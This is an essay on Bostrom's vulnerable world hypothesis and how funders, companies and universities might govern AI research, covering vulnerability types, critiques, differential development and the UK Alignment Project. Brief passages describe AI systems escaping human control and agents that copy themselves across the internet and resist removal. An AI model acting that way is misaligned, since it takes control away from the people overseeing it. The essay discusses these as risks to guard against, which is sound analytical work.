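# Governing AI research in a vulnerable world: what governments, companies and universities can do

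## The vulnerable world hypothesis and what it asks of research institutions

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued invention will at some point give people a capability that devastates civilization by default, and that only large changes in policing, global governance or human motives could prevent this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) named the claim and stated it precisely in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, but others had voiced looser versions before him. The online forum LessWrong's reference entry, *vulnerable world hypothesis*, points to Bertrand Russell's 1945 speech in the House of Lords, made after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

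Research institutions matter because universities and companies decide what to study, how to do the work and whom to tell, often well before any legislature takes notice. If nobody can take a discovery back, those early decisions may be the last easy chance to limit the harm it could do. However, Bostrom has a low opinion of most of what a cautious institution can achieve alone, and his reasons are much stronger for some dangers than for others.

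### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom pictures human creativity as pulling balls out of a giant urn. Each ball is an idea, discovery or invention, including institutional designs and ideologies, and it can't be put back once drawn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (moderately harmful, or a mixture of good and bad). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he puts down to luck, since he sees no sign that people have been especially careful.

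Bostrom's main illustration starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who on 12 September 1933 read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine", went for an irritated walk, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the hypothetical scenario Bostrom calls "easy nukes", anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

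Energy was never the obstacle to building a cheap nuclear bomb. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) estimates that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000 as wholesale electricity. The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. Nobody in 1933 could have said which figure the cost of a bomb would be closer to without knowing the physics in detail.

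"We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard," Bostrom writes, and he imagines a world in which it was easy. In that world, Szilard wants his colleagues to stop publishing. Few of them will listen unless he explains why, but explaining would spread the knowledge he is afraid of. Even if he got through to President Roosevelt, as he did in reality with Einstein's help, the government would have to shut down university physics without telling the public why. Expelled doctoral students would speculate about the reason. Some would guess right, and some of those would want to impress their friends. Physicists abroad would make the discovery on their own. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, governments might respond to the destruction of a few cities by confiscating glass and batteries and executing people on the spot for keeping them.

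Before the Manhattan Project began, the real Szilard persuaded several physicists to hold back papers on fission. Others refused because they wanted the publication or thought openness in science was sacred.

### The exact claim

The formal statement is a conditional. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has by then sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines that condition by three features of the present world:

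- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop an individual or a small group from doing something highly illegal, even something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. No dependable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital national security interests are at stake.
- Motives are diverse. Many actors care a good deal about money, power, status or comfort, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. He names these few the "apocalyptic residual".

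Bostrom also sets a threshold for "devastation": an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the people then alive. The Great Depression cut world output by perhaps 15%, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years. The threshold is therefore very high, but well short of extinction. Bostrom chose it because he wants to know what would be bad enough to justify drastic changes in how people are governed, and a catastrophe can do that without killing everyone.

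Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks the available evidence makes it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilization is not necessarily doomed, because somebody could invent an affordable defence that closes a vulnerability, or the world could leave the default condition in time.

### Four types of vulnerability, with AI examples

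Bostrom classifies vulnerabilities by what drives the destruction. In a Type-1 vulnerability, some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, will almost certainly use it to cause devastation. His main example is "easy nukes", a scenario in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still create this vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort could produce a pathogen that kills billions, civilization might last only a few years.

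In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) applies the hypothesis to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because it would speed up science. Faster discovery may lower the barriers to what he calls recipes for ruin, such as engineered pathogens or new kinds of weapon. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) supports the same worry. It likens AI to nuclear technology in its consequences but finds that AI has far lower barriers to entry and spreads faster.

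In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have the means to devastate civilization and face incentives to use them, even if their motives are not unusual. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". If the Cold War superpowers could easily have tracked each other's missile submarines, whoever attacked first would have come through almost unharmed, and mutual fear alone might have started a war. Bostrom also gives an AI example, in which a leading developer in a race to build machine superintelligence may have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing the lead to a competitor who will take bigger risks. Launching early would impose a risk on everyone else, though no one intends a disaster.

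Type-2b is the same problem spread over a great many people, each with an incentive to do something slightly damaging. The combined damage is devastating, as it would be if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is. Bostrom gives no AI example, so this one is only an illustration. Millions of firms hand their purchasing, accounts and maintenance to AI agents because each saves a little money, and each lets go of the staff who could take the work back. No single firm endangers anyone, but if the agents share a fault, the firms fail together. It is doubtful that this could halve world output for a decade, but the example has the structure of a Type-2b vulnerability.

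The last type, Type-0, is the pure accident, in which a technology carries a hidden risk and discovering it leads to devastation by default. In 1942 Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test confirmed this. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, opens a talk on the risks of superintelligence with this episode. Bostrom remarks that it was lucky the yield calculation was wrong and not the one about the atmosphere.

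*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a "state of vulnerability" in which an advanced AI system has, or could get, enough access and capability to escape human control. Only a catalyst is then needed for disaster, either misalignment (the system pursues aims its makers did not intend) or a malfunction. Such a system would illustrate Type-0 if every developer and government had examined it, agreed that it was safe and deployed it, and a fault nobody had found then triggered the disaster.

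Bostrom reserves Type-0 for bad luck, where the key actors would have gone ahead even if they had been properly coordinated. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) predicts an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Even though nobody would intend such a catastrophe, it would belong under Type-2a if developers pressed on because they expected their rivals to. Better testing inside one laboratory would not remove that cause. A good deal of disagreement about what AI companies can achieve by being careful seems to depend on which of these two types people have in mind.

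### Why Bostrom thinks little of modest remedies

Bostrom describes four ways a vulnerable world might stabilize: restricting technological development, changing the distribution of human motives, establishing extremely effective preventive policing, or establishing effective global governance. He expects little from the first two.

A general halt to invention is hardly realistic, and permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom instead favours selective restraint. He would discourage research on laser isotope separation, which could make it easier to enrich uranium for weapons, and would slow dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. But this only buys time, and it offers no lasting answer where a defence is much harder to build than the weapon.

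Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by only about 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a black ball would be. Suppose a new technology makes it easy for an average person to kill at least a million people. Bostrom thinks the true figure is about equally likely to be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. To kill 15% of a world of eight billion, or 1.2 billion people, the number of attackers needed would be about 1,200, 120, 12, two or one, respectively. Halving the number of willing attackers changes the outcome only if the number needed is between half the current number and the full number, which is unlikely when the number needed could vary over several powers of ten.

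Bostrom does not write out the arithmetic, but it is easy to reconstruct. If N willing attackers can get the technology, and the number needed for devastation is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range from one up to some figure above N, then the probability of devastation is proportional to log N. Halving N therefore reduces that probability by the fraction log 2 / log N, which is 10% for a thousand attackers and 5% for a million. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence. In a world of eight billion, one in a million is 8,000 people, and halving that number would reduce the probability by just under 8%.

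The result depends entirely on the starting assumption, which someone with firm knowledge of a particular technology could replace. Still, the calculation is discouraging for anyone hoping to screen out dangerous people across a whole field, because removing even half of them has so little effect. Bostrom makes one exception, which concerns research institutions. When a dangerous technology first appears, it may be hard to use and need special equipment, so that for some years only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory can do harm with it. Screening those few more closely could reduce the risk significantly while others prepare defences.

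He then considers more ordinary precautions. Secrecy fails when others make the same discovery independently. Restrictions on materials fail when the ingredients are widely available, and deterrence fails against people who don't mind being caught. More caution and risk assessment is, in his words, "a weak and limited strategy". One actor's caution may not help much against Type-2a and does basically nothing about Type-1 or Type-2b. It could help against Type-0 if the actor who takes the decisive step is careful and many careless ones don't follow. Risk assessment lowers risk only if somebody acts on the result, and it can raise risk by creating an information hazard, a danger that arises from spreading true information.

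The remaining options are policing and global governance. For Type-1 vulnerabilities, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing, and officers watch the suspicious cases and can send a drone or a police unit. He estimates that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would take less than 1% of global GDP. For Type-2a vulnerabilities, domestic surveillance is not enough because the states themselves are the danger, so he proposes an authority able to stop states from using the technology destructively. He thinks the two measures together would stabilize most vulnerabilities.

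Bostrom doubts that the world could wait until a black ball comes into view before building the surveillance and global governance needed to deal with it. The superpowers lived with the acknowledged threat of nuclear war for decades, at a cost of well over ten trillion dollars, and achieved only limited disarmament. A surveillance system would take years to build, while the warning might come only hours or days ahead. He says more than once that he is not recommending such powers. The hypothesis gives one reason in favour of them, roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable, which must be weighed against opposing reasons that he mostly leaves out.

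### What research measures could do against each type

Bostrom's reasoning about caution, secrecy, access and governance extends fairly directly to university reviews and company approval procedures, though he never rates them individually. In the table, "internal gates" are points inside an organization at which work stops until a named person or body approves it.

| Measure | Type-0: hidden accident | Type-1: easy mass destruction | Type-2a: incentives on the powerful | Type-2b: many small harms |
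|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic choice | Helps only if the danger shows in advance | Delays the discovery; others may still make it | Weak, because a rival can take up the topic | Weak, though researchers can work on harmless substitutes |
| Project review | Good fit: a second look at the reasoning before the experiment | Some help: reviewers can ask whether the results would make an attack easier | Little, because reviewers cannot call off a race | Little, because each project looks harmless alone |
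| Internal gates | Good fit for the first developer, until careless ones follow | Some help while only a few people have access | Little if competitors carry on | Almost none |
| Publication control | Little; secrecy may even keep critics from spotting the error | Buys time until a leak or a rediscovery | Mixed: may slow rivals or alarm them | Little, because the harmful practice is no secret |
| Law | Extends the check to every developer in the country | Can restrict access, materials and equipment | Restrains domestic rivals but not foreign ones | Strong at home: can tax or ban the practice |
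| Agreements between states | Keep careless developers from following careful ones | Remove safe havens with lax rules | The main remedy | The main remedy where the harm crosses borders |

An institution acting alone is most effective against accidents. It can mostly just delay the harm from Type-1 vulnerabilities. It can do very little about the two types driven by incentives, because only rules that also cover its competitors address the cause.

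Some researchers who now choose their topics for the sake of safety accept this ranking. Jacob Tsimerman announced in 2026, right after receiving a Fields Medal, that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety. Gowers (2026) reports in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that Tsimerman readily admits an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more than better mathematical foundations, especially in the short term. He made the change anyway because he wants everyone to help. Gowers supports him by calculating that if mathematicians lowered the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million. The arithmetic is correct, but the 0.1% is an assumption, and the case for choosing the topic depends on it.

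### From the hypothesis to research oversight

Someone could believe the hypothesis and still see no point in reviewing research, because the case for review needs several further premises. Bostrom touches on most of them but doesn't set them out as an argument.

1. Further research has a real chance of producing a black ball. This is weaker than the hypothesis, which says that continued development will get there. A modest probability is enough, given the stakes.
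2. Once a dangerous discovery has spread, nobody can recall it. The easy-nukes story is an argument for this premise, and few people dispute it.
3. Reviewers can tell, better than chance, which work is dangerous before anyone does it. In the original urn they could not, because the colour of every ball comes as a surprise. Bostrom has to amend the picture: the balls have textures, and texture goes some way to predicting colour.
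4. An institution that holds back changes when a capability arrives, or who gets it first.
5. Somebody uses the time gained to build defences or better institutions.
6. The oversight costs less, in lost benefits and in abuse of power, than the risk it removes.

If all six hold, institutions should review at least some research for what its results would make possible, as well as for harm done during the work. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion. As one of several partial measures, he supports having funding bodies and ethics committees consider whether the hoped-for findings would lower the skill a bioterrorist needs, as well as the risks to laboratory workers, test animals and human subjects.

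The premise about foresight is weaker the further research is from application. Laser isotope separation was recognizably a proliferation problem, but nobody in the 1920s could have flagged quantum mechanics as a step toward the atomic bomb. The argument therefore supports scrutiny of research near application much better than scrutiny of basic science, and a committee that treated the two alike would mostly be guessing.

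Researchers usually object that holding back makes no difference because somebody else will do the work. Bostrom replies that if a scientist's efforts truly made no difference to when a discovery arrives, they would be a waste of money and the scientist should stop for that reason. If they do make a difference, stopping delays the discovery, and even a month may count when each month without a defence carries a serious risk. This argument works for the timing of a discovery but less well for its release, because one dissenter is enough to publish it. If twenty groups hold the same dangerous result and each has a 10% chance of deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does so is about 88%. Bostrom and two co-authors named the general problem the unilateralist's curse, and it is a reason for institutions to agree on a rule beforehand.

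Delay only postpones the danger unless somebody uses the time gained to work on defenses. This may be the easiest premise to forget, and the reviewing institution cannot control whether it holds.

### Is the world becoming more vulnerable?

The economist Robin Hanson responded to Bostrom's paper in a 2018 post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, before the paper appeared in a journal. He grants that Bostrom does not claim the world is vulnerable, but he questions the wider belief that individuals and small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, computers and other technologies. He says he has not seen a data series showing such a trend. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who argued in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who looked at an index of weapon lethality and found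 no strong trend in the damage small actors do. An AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar on that index, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

This is a fair challenge to anyone who says the danger is already rising. It is weaker as evidence against the hypothesis, because a black ball would show up as a sudden jump. Data on deaths per bomb up to 1944 would not have predicted the atomic bombings of 1945. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the US armed forces, assured people, speaking as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy did have expertise, having taught physics and chemistry. A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that dollars per death can also mislead, because someone who steals a weapon does not pay what it cost to develop. The same problem applies to a trained AI model, which is expensive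 to make but cheap to copy.

Humanity's long record without catastrophe rules out little about the danger of future inventions. The best figures come from *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, by the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok, a critic of Bostrom. He guesses that humanity has made between 220 million and a billion inventions and discoveries. On the higher count, for a safe record to be more likely than not, each batch of 100,000 must have had at least a 99.993% chance of causing no catastrophe. If the pace of invention keeps growing as it has, people might make three billion inventions a year two centuries from now, or 30,000 batches. At the same rate, the chance of getting through a single year safely would be about 12%. Tabarrok does not offer this as a forecast, and by then a longer safe record would imply a higher minimum level of safety per batch.

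Hanson's other objection has more force for policy. He fears that extreme, unlikely scenarios make bad governance, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. For every such scenario that calls for more control, there may be one that calls for less, and weighing them against each other is close to impossible. This seems right as an argument against a worldwide surveillance system, but adding a few questions to a funding application takes so little effort that nobody needs to settle the probability of catastrophe first.

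### The friendly world

Nielsen calls the opposite view the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic default condition. He describes it as a very rough converse of Bostrom's hypothesis and sees a continuum between the two. They also set different thresholds for harm. A technology that reliably killed a fifth of humanity and then did no further harm would count as devastation for Bostrom but could still fit a friendly world.

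On this view, societies should pursue science aggressively and restrict only plainly harmful uses, for example by banning leaded petrol and asbestos without restricting the chemistry that led to them. Nielsen says he implicitly believed this for most of his life. A good deal of history supports the view, and most science funding is still based on it.

The best reply is his own thought experiment about a planet whose air is carbon dioxide and whose sand is magnesium, with each grain sealed in a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would never have seen one. Magnesium, however, burns hot enough to pull oxygen out of carbon dioxide. Once the inhabitants understood enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, they could start a fire that might consume everything in its path. Until then, everything they observed would have suggested that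 their world was safe, when only their ignorance was protecting them. He has done only basic checks on the chemistry, but the point doesn't depend on this particular planet.

The example shows that a vulnerable world is conceivable, but it isn't evidence about whether Earth is one. Nielsen concedes that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual sense, because it concerns all possible future technologies and the danger of each depends on which others exist alongside it. Fire, for example, is much less of a threat to a city with fire engines and building codes. He takes the hypothesis seriously enough to doubt that open, aggressive exploration of basic science should go on forever, but he does not yet know what should replace it.

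### Open progress as the safer course

Tabarrok argues that even in a vulnerable world the remedy is to invent more, faster and across more fields, because dangerous technologies have antidotes. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems would protect against bioterrorism as effectively as surveillance would. In his simplest model, the urn holds one black ball and one white ball that neutralizes it. When the balls are drawn one at a time, the black one comes first half the time. Drawing both together ensures that the antidote arrives with the danger. More people drawing at once raises the odds that an antidote arrives in time, and drawing faster shortens the wait when it comes late.

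He also thinks states would steer technology badly. An overly broad rule holds back defenses along with weapons. If governments banned laser enrichment of uranium, companies like GE and Hitachi, which want it for power stations, would comply but North Korea would not, so the ban would shift the technology toward its worst users.

A commenter on Tabarrok's essay pointed out a gap in his model. Drawing a ball from the urn represents a discovery, which protects nobody until it is put to use. A pathogen may need only one release in one place, whereas a vaccine has to be made, shipped and given to billions of people, so disaster could follow even if both were discovered on the same day. However, far more people want to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one, which helps the defence catch up. Tabarrok also assumes that the urn contains an antidote for every black ball, whereas Bostrom leaves open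 the possibility that nothing can protect against some weapons, perhaps including nuclear ones.

The argument still supports targeting measures carefully, because one that delays a dangerous capability and its defence by the same amount gains nothing. Such targeting is difficult in AI, where, as Tabarrok notes, safety research and capability research are often hard to tell apart.

### Oversight as a road to tyranny

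The most serious objection, which Bostrom raises himself, is that stronger surveillance and global governance could do more harm than the catastrophes they are meant to prevent. Better tools of social control could help despots survive rebellion, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might permanently end political progress. Even a surveillance system left on standby would be what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

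Tabarrok goes further, writing that states carried out the human acts that have come closest to the 15% threshold. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of the world's people, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's. He argues that a global surveillance state would have to crush dissent to keep its position. It would want nuclear weapons and powerful AI, and it would have reason to look for black balls while forbidding everyone else to work on countermeasures.

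Several commenters object that Tabarrok treats Bostrom's analysis as a plan, and Bostrom's text largely supports them. Bostrom also argues for something narrower than general control, the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns. He suggests designs in which several independent parties must consent before the system operates, and he thinks that starting a careful project in calm times might prevent a brutal one from being started in a panic. Nielsen hopes for "provably beneficial surveillance" that would protect liberty while suppressing catastrophic risks, though he has not worked out how. But the institutions they hope for do not exist, and Tabarrok is still right that no known design has prevented the abuse of such power.

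Research oversight needs far less surveillance and coercion. A committee that reads proposals has no cameras in anyone's home and cannot imprison anybody. But its power can still be abused on a smaller scale. Established companies may welcome rules that keep newcomers out, and a government may restrict civilian research while exempting its own military. Secrecy makes this worse, because outsiders cannot check a refusal if they aren't told the reasons for it. In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland explained in *The Progressive* how the hydrogen bomb works, over the objections of the US Department of Energy. He did so partly because he thought that letting a few designated experts declare topics off-limits protected the nuclear establishment from scrutiny.

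The disagreement is mostly about compulsion. Tabarrok, who wants almost no state direction of technology, does not object to researchers avoiding work that seems obviously dangerous, and he accepts that moderate policing of the riskiest technologies could bring some easy gains. He thinks how much effort researchers should put into choosing the right field depends on how well anyone can predict what the work will lead to.

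## Deciding which AI research to fund or forgo

AI research needs money, computing time and approval, so the people who grant these can influence what gets studied without forbidding anything. A funder can reserve money for protective work. A department head decides whom to hire and which doctoral topics to accept, and a company's research director decides which teams get computing time. They can also attach conditions to the money or keep a short list of work their institution will not do. Legislatures can ban a line of research, but institutions can turn down a project without a law.

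Choosing which AI research to fund or forgo only helps if someone can at least sometimes tell protective research from dangerous research beforehand. The reason to try comes from Bostrom's idea of differential technological development, which is much older than his vulnerable world hypothesis.

### Why the order of arrival matters

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom proposed the principle of slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. He thought that if a technology is feasible and could make a lot of money, probably nobody can prevent it in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. A ban that some people evade may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but with a machine that copies itself in the wild, a single breach could be the end of humanity. People can still influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. In biotechnology,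 the principle meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

Order still matters, Bostrom argued in 2019, even if people will eventually build everything that can be built. Ideally the protection exists before the weapon does. If it comes later, a shorter gap means that luck and makeshift countermeasures have to hold for less time. The date also determines what sort of society receives the invention. If civilization is slowly getting better at handling dangerous technologies, a delay hands the danger to people who can cope with it better. (If institutions are getting worse, the same reasoning counts against delay.)

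An example with invented numbers shows how much the gap between a danger and its defence can matter. Suppose a dangerous AI capability arrives four years before the defence against it, and each year without the defence carries a 10% chance of disaster. The chance of getting through all four years is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the cumulative risk is about 34%. If funders delay the capability by one year and speed up the defence by one year, the gap shrinks to two years and the risk falls to about 19%, even though the capability still arrives.

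| Invented scenario | Years without a defence | Chance of disaster each year | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4 | 10% | 34% |
| Danger one year later, defence one year earlier | 2 | 10% | 19% |
| Danger and defence both one year earlier | 4 | 10% | 34% |
| Danger two years earlier, defence one year earlier | 5 | 10% | 41% |
| Same dates, but society is harder to harm | 4 | 5% | 19% |

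The calculation assumes that the yearly chance of disaster stays constant, that one safe year is no evidence about the next, and that the defence works completely on the day it arrives. It also assumes that funders can move the two dates separately and that delay does no harm. Some of these assumptions will fail in real cases. A vaccine takes months to reach people, for instance, and delaying a useful technology deprives them of its benefits. The gain also depends on the yearly chance of disaster. If that chance is 50%, narrowing the gap from four years to two lowers the total risk only from 94% to 75%.

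### Knowing a project's effects in advance

The assumption that funders can move the dates separately is the hardest to meet, because they would have to know which projects move which date. David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A young technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to say what should change. By the time the harms are clear, so many people and firms depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Bostrom cites the book when he concedes that his principle is difficult to apply.

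A grant panel reading a proposal has far less evidence than a company with a finished product, and even the company can misjudge how its product will perform. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a tool that the software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts.

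Bostrom's own sorting shows how hard these decisions are. In *Existential Risks* he put superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting. He granted that it was dangerous but thought humanity would have to face the danger eventually. If superintelligence came before advanced nanotechnology, it could help build defences against destructive nanomachines quickly, whereas nanotechnology arriving first would do little to make superintelligence safer. This argument about sequence is coherent, but a funder who followed it would have sped up the technology that Nielsen now fears will produce recipes for ruin, and the 2019 paper itself uses a race to superintelligence as an example of a vulnerability.

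In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as an almost random draw from an urn and then tries to police the results. Ćirković would rather map possible technologies to identify the dangerous "black balls" in advance, presumably so that people can avoid developing them. The map would resemble the "tech tree" of a strategy game, which shows what each invention depends on and what it leads to. Researchers could build it from expert surveys, patent analysis and simulations, using scoring methods that tolerate vague and conflicting inputs. One team has already applied such methods to aerospace.

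Ćirković considers the objection that the space of possible technologies is too complex to map, because a technology nobody has predicted probably has only tenuous links to existing knowledge, and because some dangers would arise through social processes that are very hard to model. He replies that people have often declared things impossible shortly before somebody did them. Auguste Comte said nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of, and Orville Wright said no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris. He concludes that the burden of proof lies with the sceptic.

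That reply is weak, because a list of mistaken pessimists shows only that pessimists can be wrong. He also compares the mapmaker to a car mechanic, who can find a fault without knowing every part, but mechanics have seen many cars break down, and nobody has seen another civilization develop its technologies. A really good map would also be an information hazard, because it would show attackers where to look. A map of one field for the next few years, updated as results come in, seems feasible and is about all a funder needs to decide on this year's proposals.

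The same AI research can advance both safety and capability, a difficulty that Tabarrok noted and that no map removes. The usual example is training models on people's ratings of their answers. Safety researchers helped develop this method to make AI follow human intentions, and it then helped turn language models into popular products. Similarly, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points out that hacking skill helps attackers find weaknesses and also helps the companies that defend against them.

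Funders can welcome the commercial benefits of safety research. When the UK government announced its fund for alignment research, meaning research on making AI systems act as people intend, it argued that solving alignment would increase adoption by building trust and would keep Britain competitive. That may well be true. But if safer models lead companies to deploy more powerful ones sooner, the research brings forward both the safeguards and the more powerful systems, and it reduces the risk only if it brings the safeguards forward by more.

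### Should funders sort research at all?

Together, these difficulties make a serious case for not trying. Suppose, with the same invented numbers, that a panel picks one "protective" project. If the panel is right, the gap shrinks from four years to three, and if it is wrong, the gap grows to five. A panel that is always right cuts the risk from 34% to 27%, but one that is right six times in ten cuts it only to about 33%. To get that small reduction, the funder has made researchers describe their work in whatever terms the panel likes, and may have rejected a project that would have produced a defence. A rival may also carry out the dangerous project that the panel refused.

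Nobody has to sort all research into safe and dangerous. Judgements are much more accurate at the extremes, and Bostrom says that some implications of the principle "seem fairly obvious". He would have researchers stay away from bioweapons and from any form of geoengineering that would let random individuals drastically alter the climate, and think twice before speeding up enabling technologies such as DNA synthesis machines. He would boost tools for monitoring disease outbreaks and detecting secret weapons programmes. An AI laboratory could write a similar list. It might refuse to train a model for making pathogens more transmissible, or to build agents that copy themselves across the internet and resist removal. Entries have to be that narrow, because a rule against "dangerous AI research" would leave every decision to whoever interprets it.

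Funders already forecast the effects of research when they ask applicants what good a project will do, and they can revise a forecast that turns out to be wrong. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that can be corrected later, which for a funder would mean paying in stages and reviewing the project before each stage.

This reply works for the clear cases, but most AI research falls in the middle, where a panel's guess is worth little. Funders would probably do better to judge those proposals on ordinary scientific merit.

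### What funders did in 2025 and 2026

Funders have done more to promote protective work than to exclude dangerous work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, leads a fund called the Alignment Project, which opened in July 2025 with £15 million. The UK government's grant notice, *The Alignment Project*, called for research on how to design AI systems that do not attempt actions threatening collective security, and how to stop systems that attempt them.

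By February 2026 the total had grown to £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put OpenAI's share at £5.6 million and announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. That averages about £450,000 per project. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, and recipients could also get computing time and help from the institute's researchers. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area and Transformer's main backer, paid for about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in 2024.

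The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* sets out the conditions for the funding. Applicants had to pass due diligence checks, and companies accepted extra terms. Shortlisted teams spent about four weeks improving their proposals with a sponsor before a separate panel assessed them. The fund pays monthly in arrears, once researchers have reported on their milestones, and requires a final report.

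Nearly all of the Alignment Project's grant terms are meant to get researchers to deliver. Its five published criteria are relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. Risk is mentioned only as part of feasibility, and none of the criteria covers whether the results could speed up a dangerous capability. Stanford, by contrast, has made some AI grants conditional on a review of the project's effects on society. The Alignment Project therefore applies only the half of Bostrom's principle that favours speeding up defences. Its monthly payments could also serve the other half, slowing dangerous capabilities, because they give the funder regular opportunities to reconsider work that has become worrying.

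Protective research also needs sustained funding. The February announcement promised a second round for the summer of 2026. The UK AI Security Institute later closed applications and said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The fund's grants last one year by default, which is short for a researcher considering a change of field.

Another problem is that AI companies pay for some of the research on their own products. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business back the Alignment Project alongside OpenAI, and each funder may score applications by its own criteria. Conditions that bind the funder can help. OpenAI committed $2 million in November 2026 to a research network on AI and children. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) reports that the research teams keep control of their conclusions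 and publish negative or inconclusive findings. This protects the findings but does less to protect the choice of questions, because a company can still decline to pay for a study it would rather not see.

Some evidence suggests that companies' interests shape which questions researchers study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five leading companies and six US universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Corporate research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic ones dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, or use in medicine and finance. The low academic figure suggests that commercial motives are only part of the explanation. Strauss and colleagues also attribute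 the gap to a lack of data, since the companies hold the records of how people use their models. A funder that wants this research may therefore have to negotiate access to those records as well as pay salaries.

### Resilience as an alternative to restriction

A funder can avoid much of the difficulty of telling safe research from dangerous research by paying for work that makes society harder to harm, regardless of who builds a dangerous system. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call this kind of resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protections beyond aligning models and keeping them from people who would misuse them. They accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, but object to preserving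 the status quo as a goal in itself. Their essay announces a new research organization that will work on resilience, so they have a stake in the case for it.

The argument is strong where restrictions are incomplete or easy to get around. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* notes that some developers release models without safeguards and that users can cheaply remove safeguards from other models, especially those anyone can download. In the invented example, halving the yearly chance of disaster for four years reduces the risk about as much as halving the gap does. Lowering the yearly chance also doesn't require predicting which laboratory will produce the danger, although someone still has to guess what kind of harm to prepare for.

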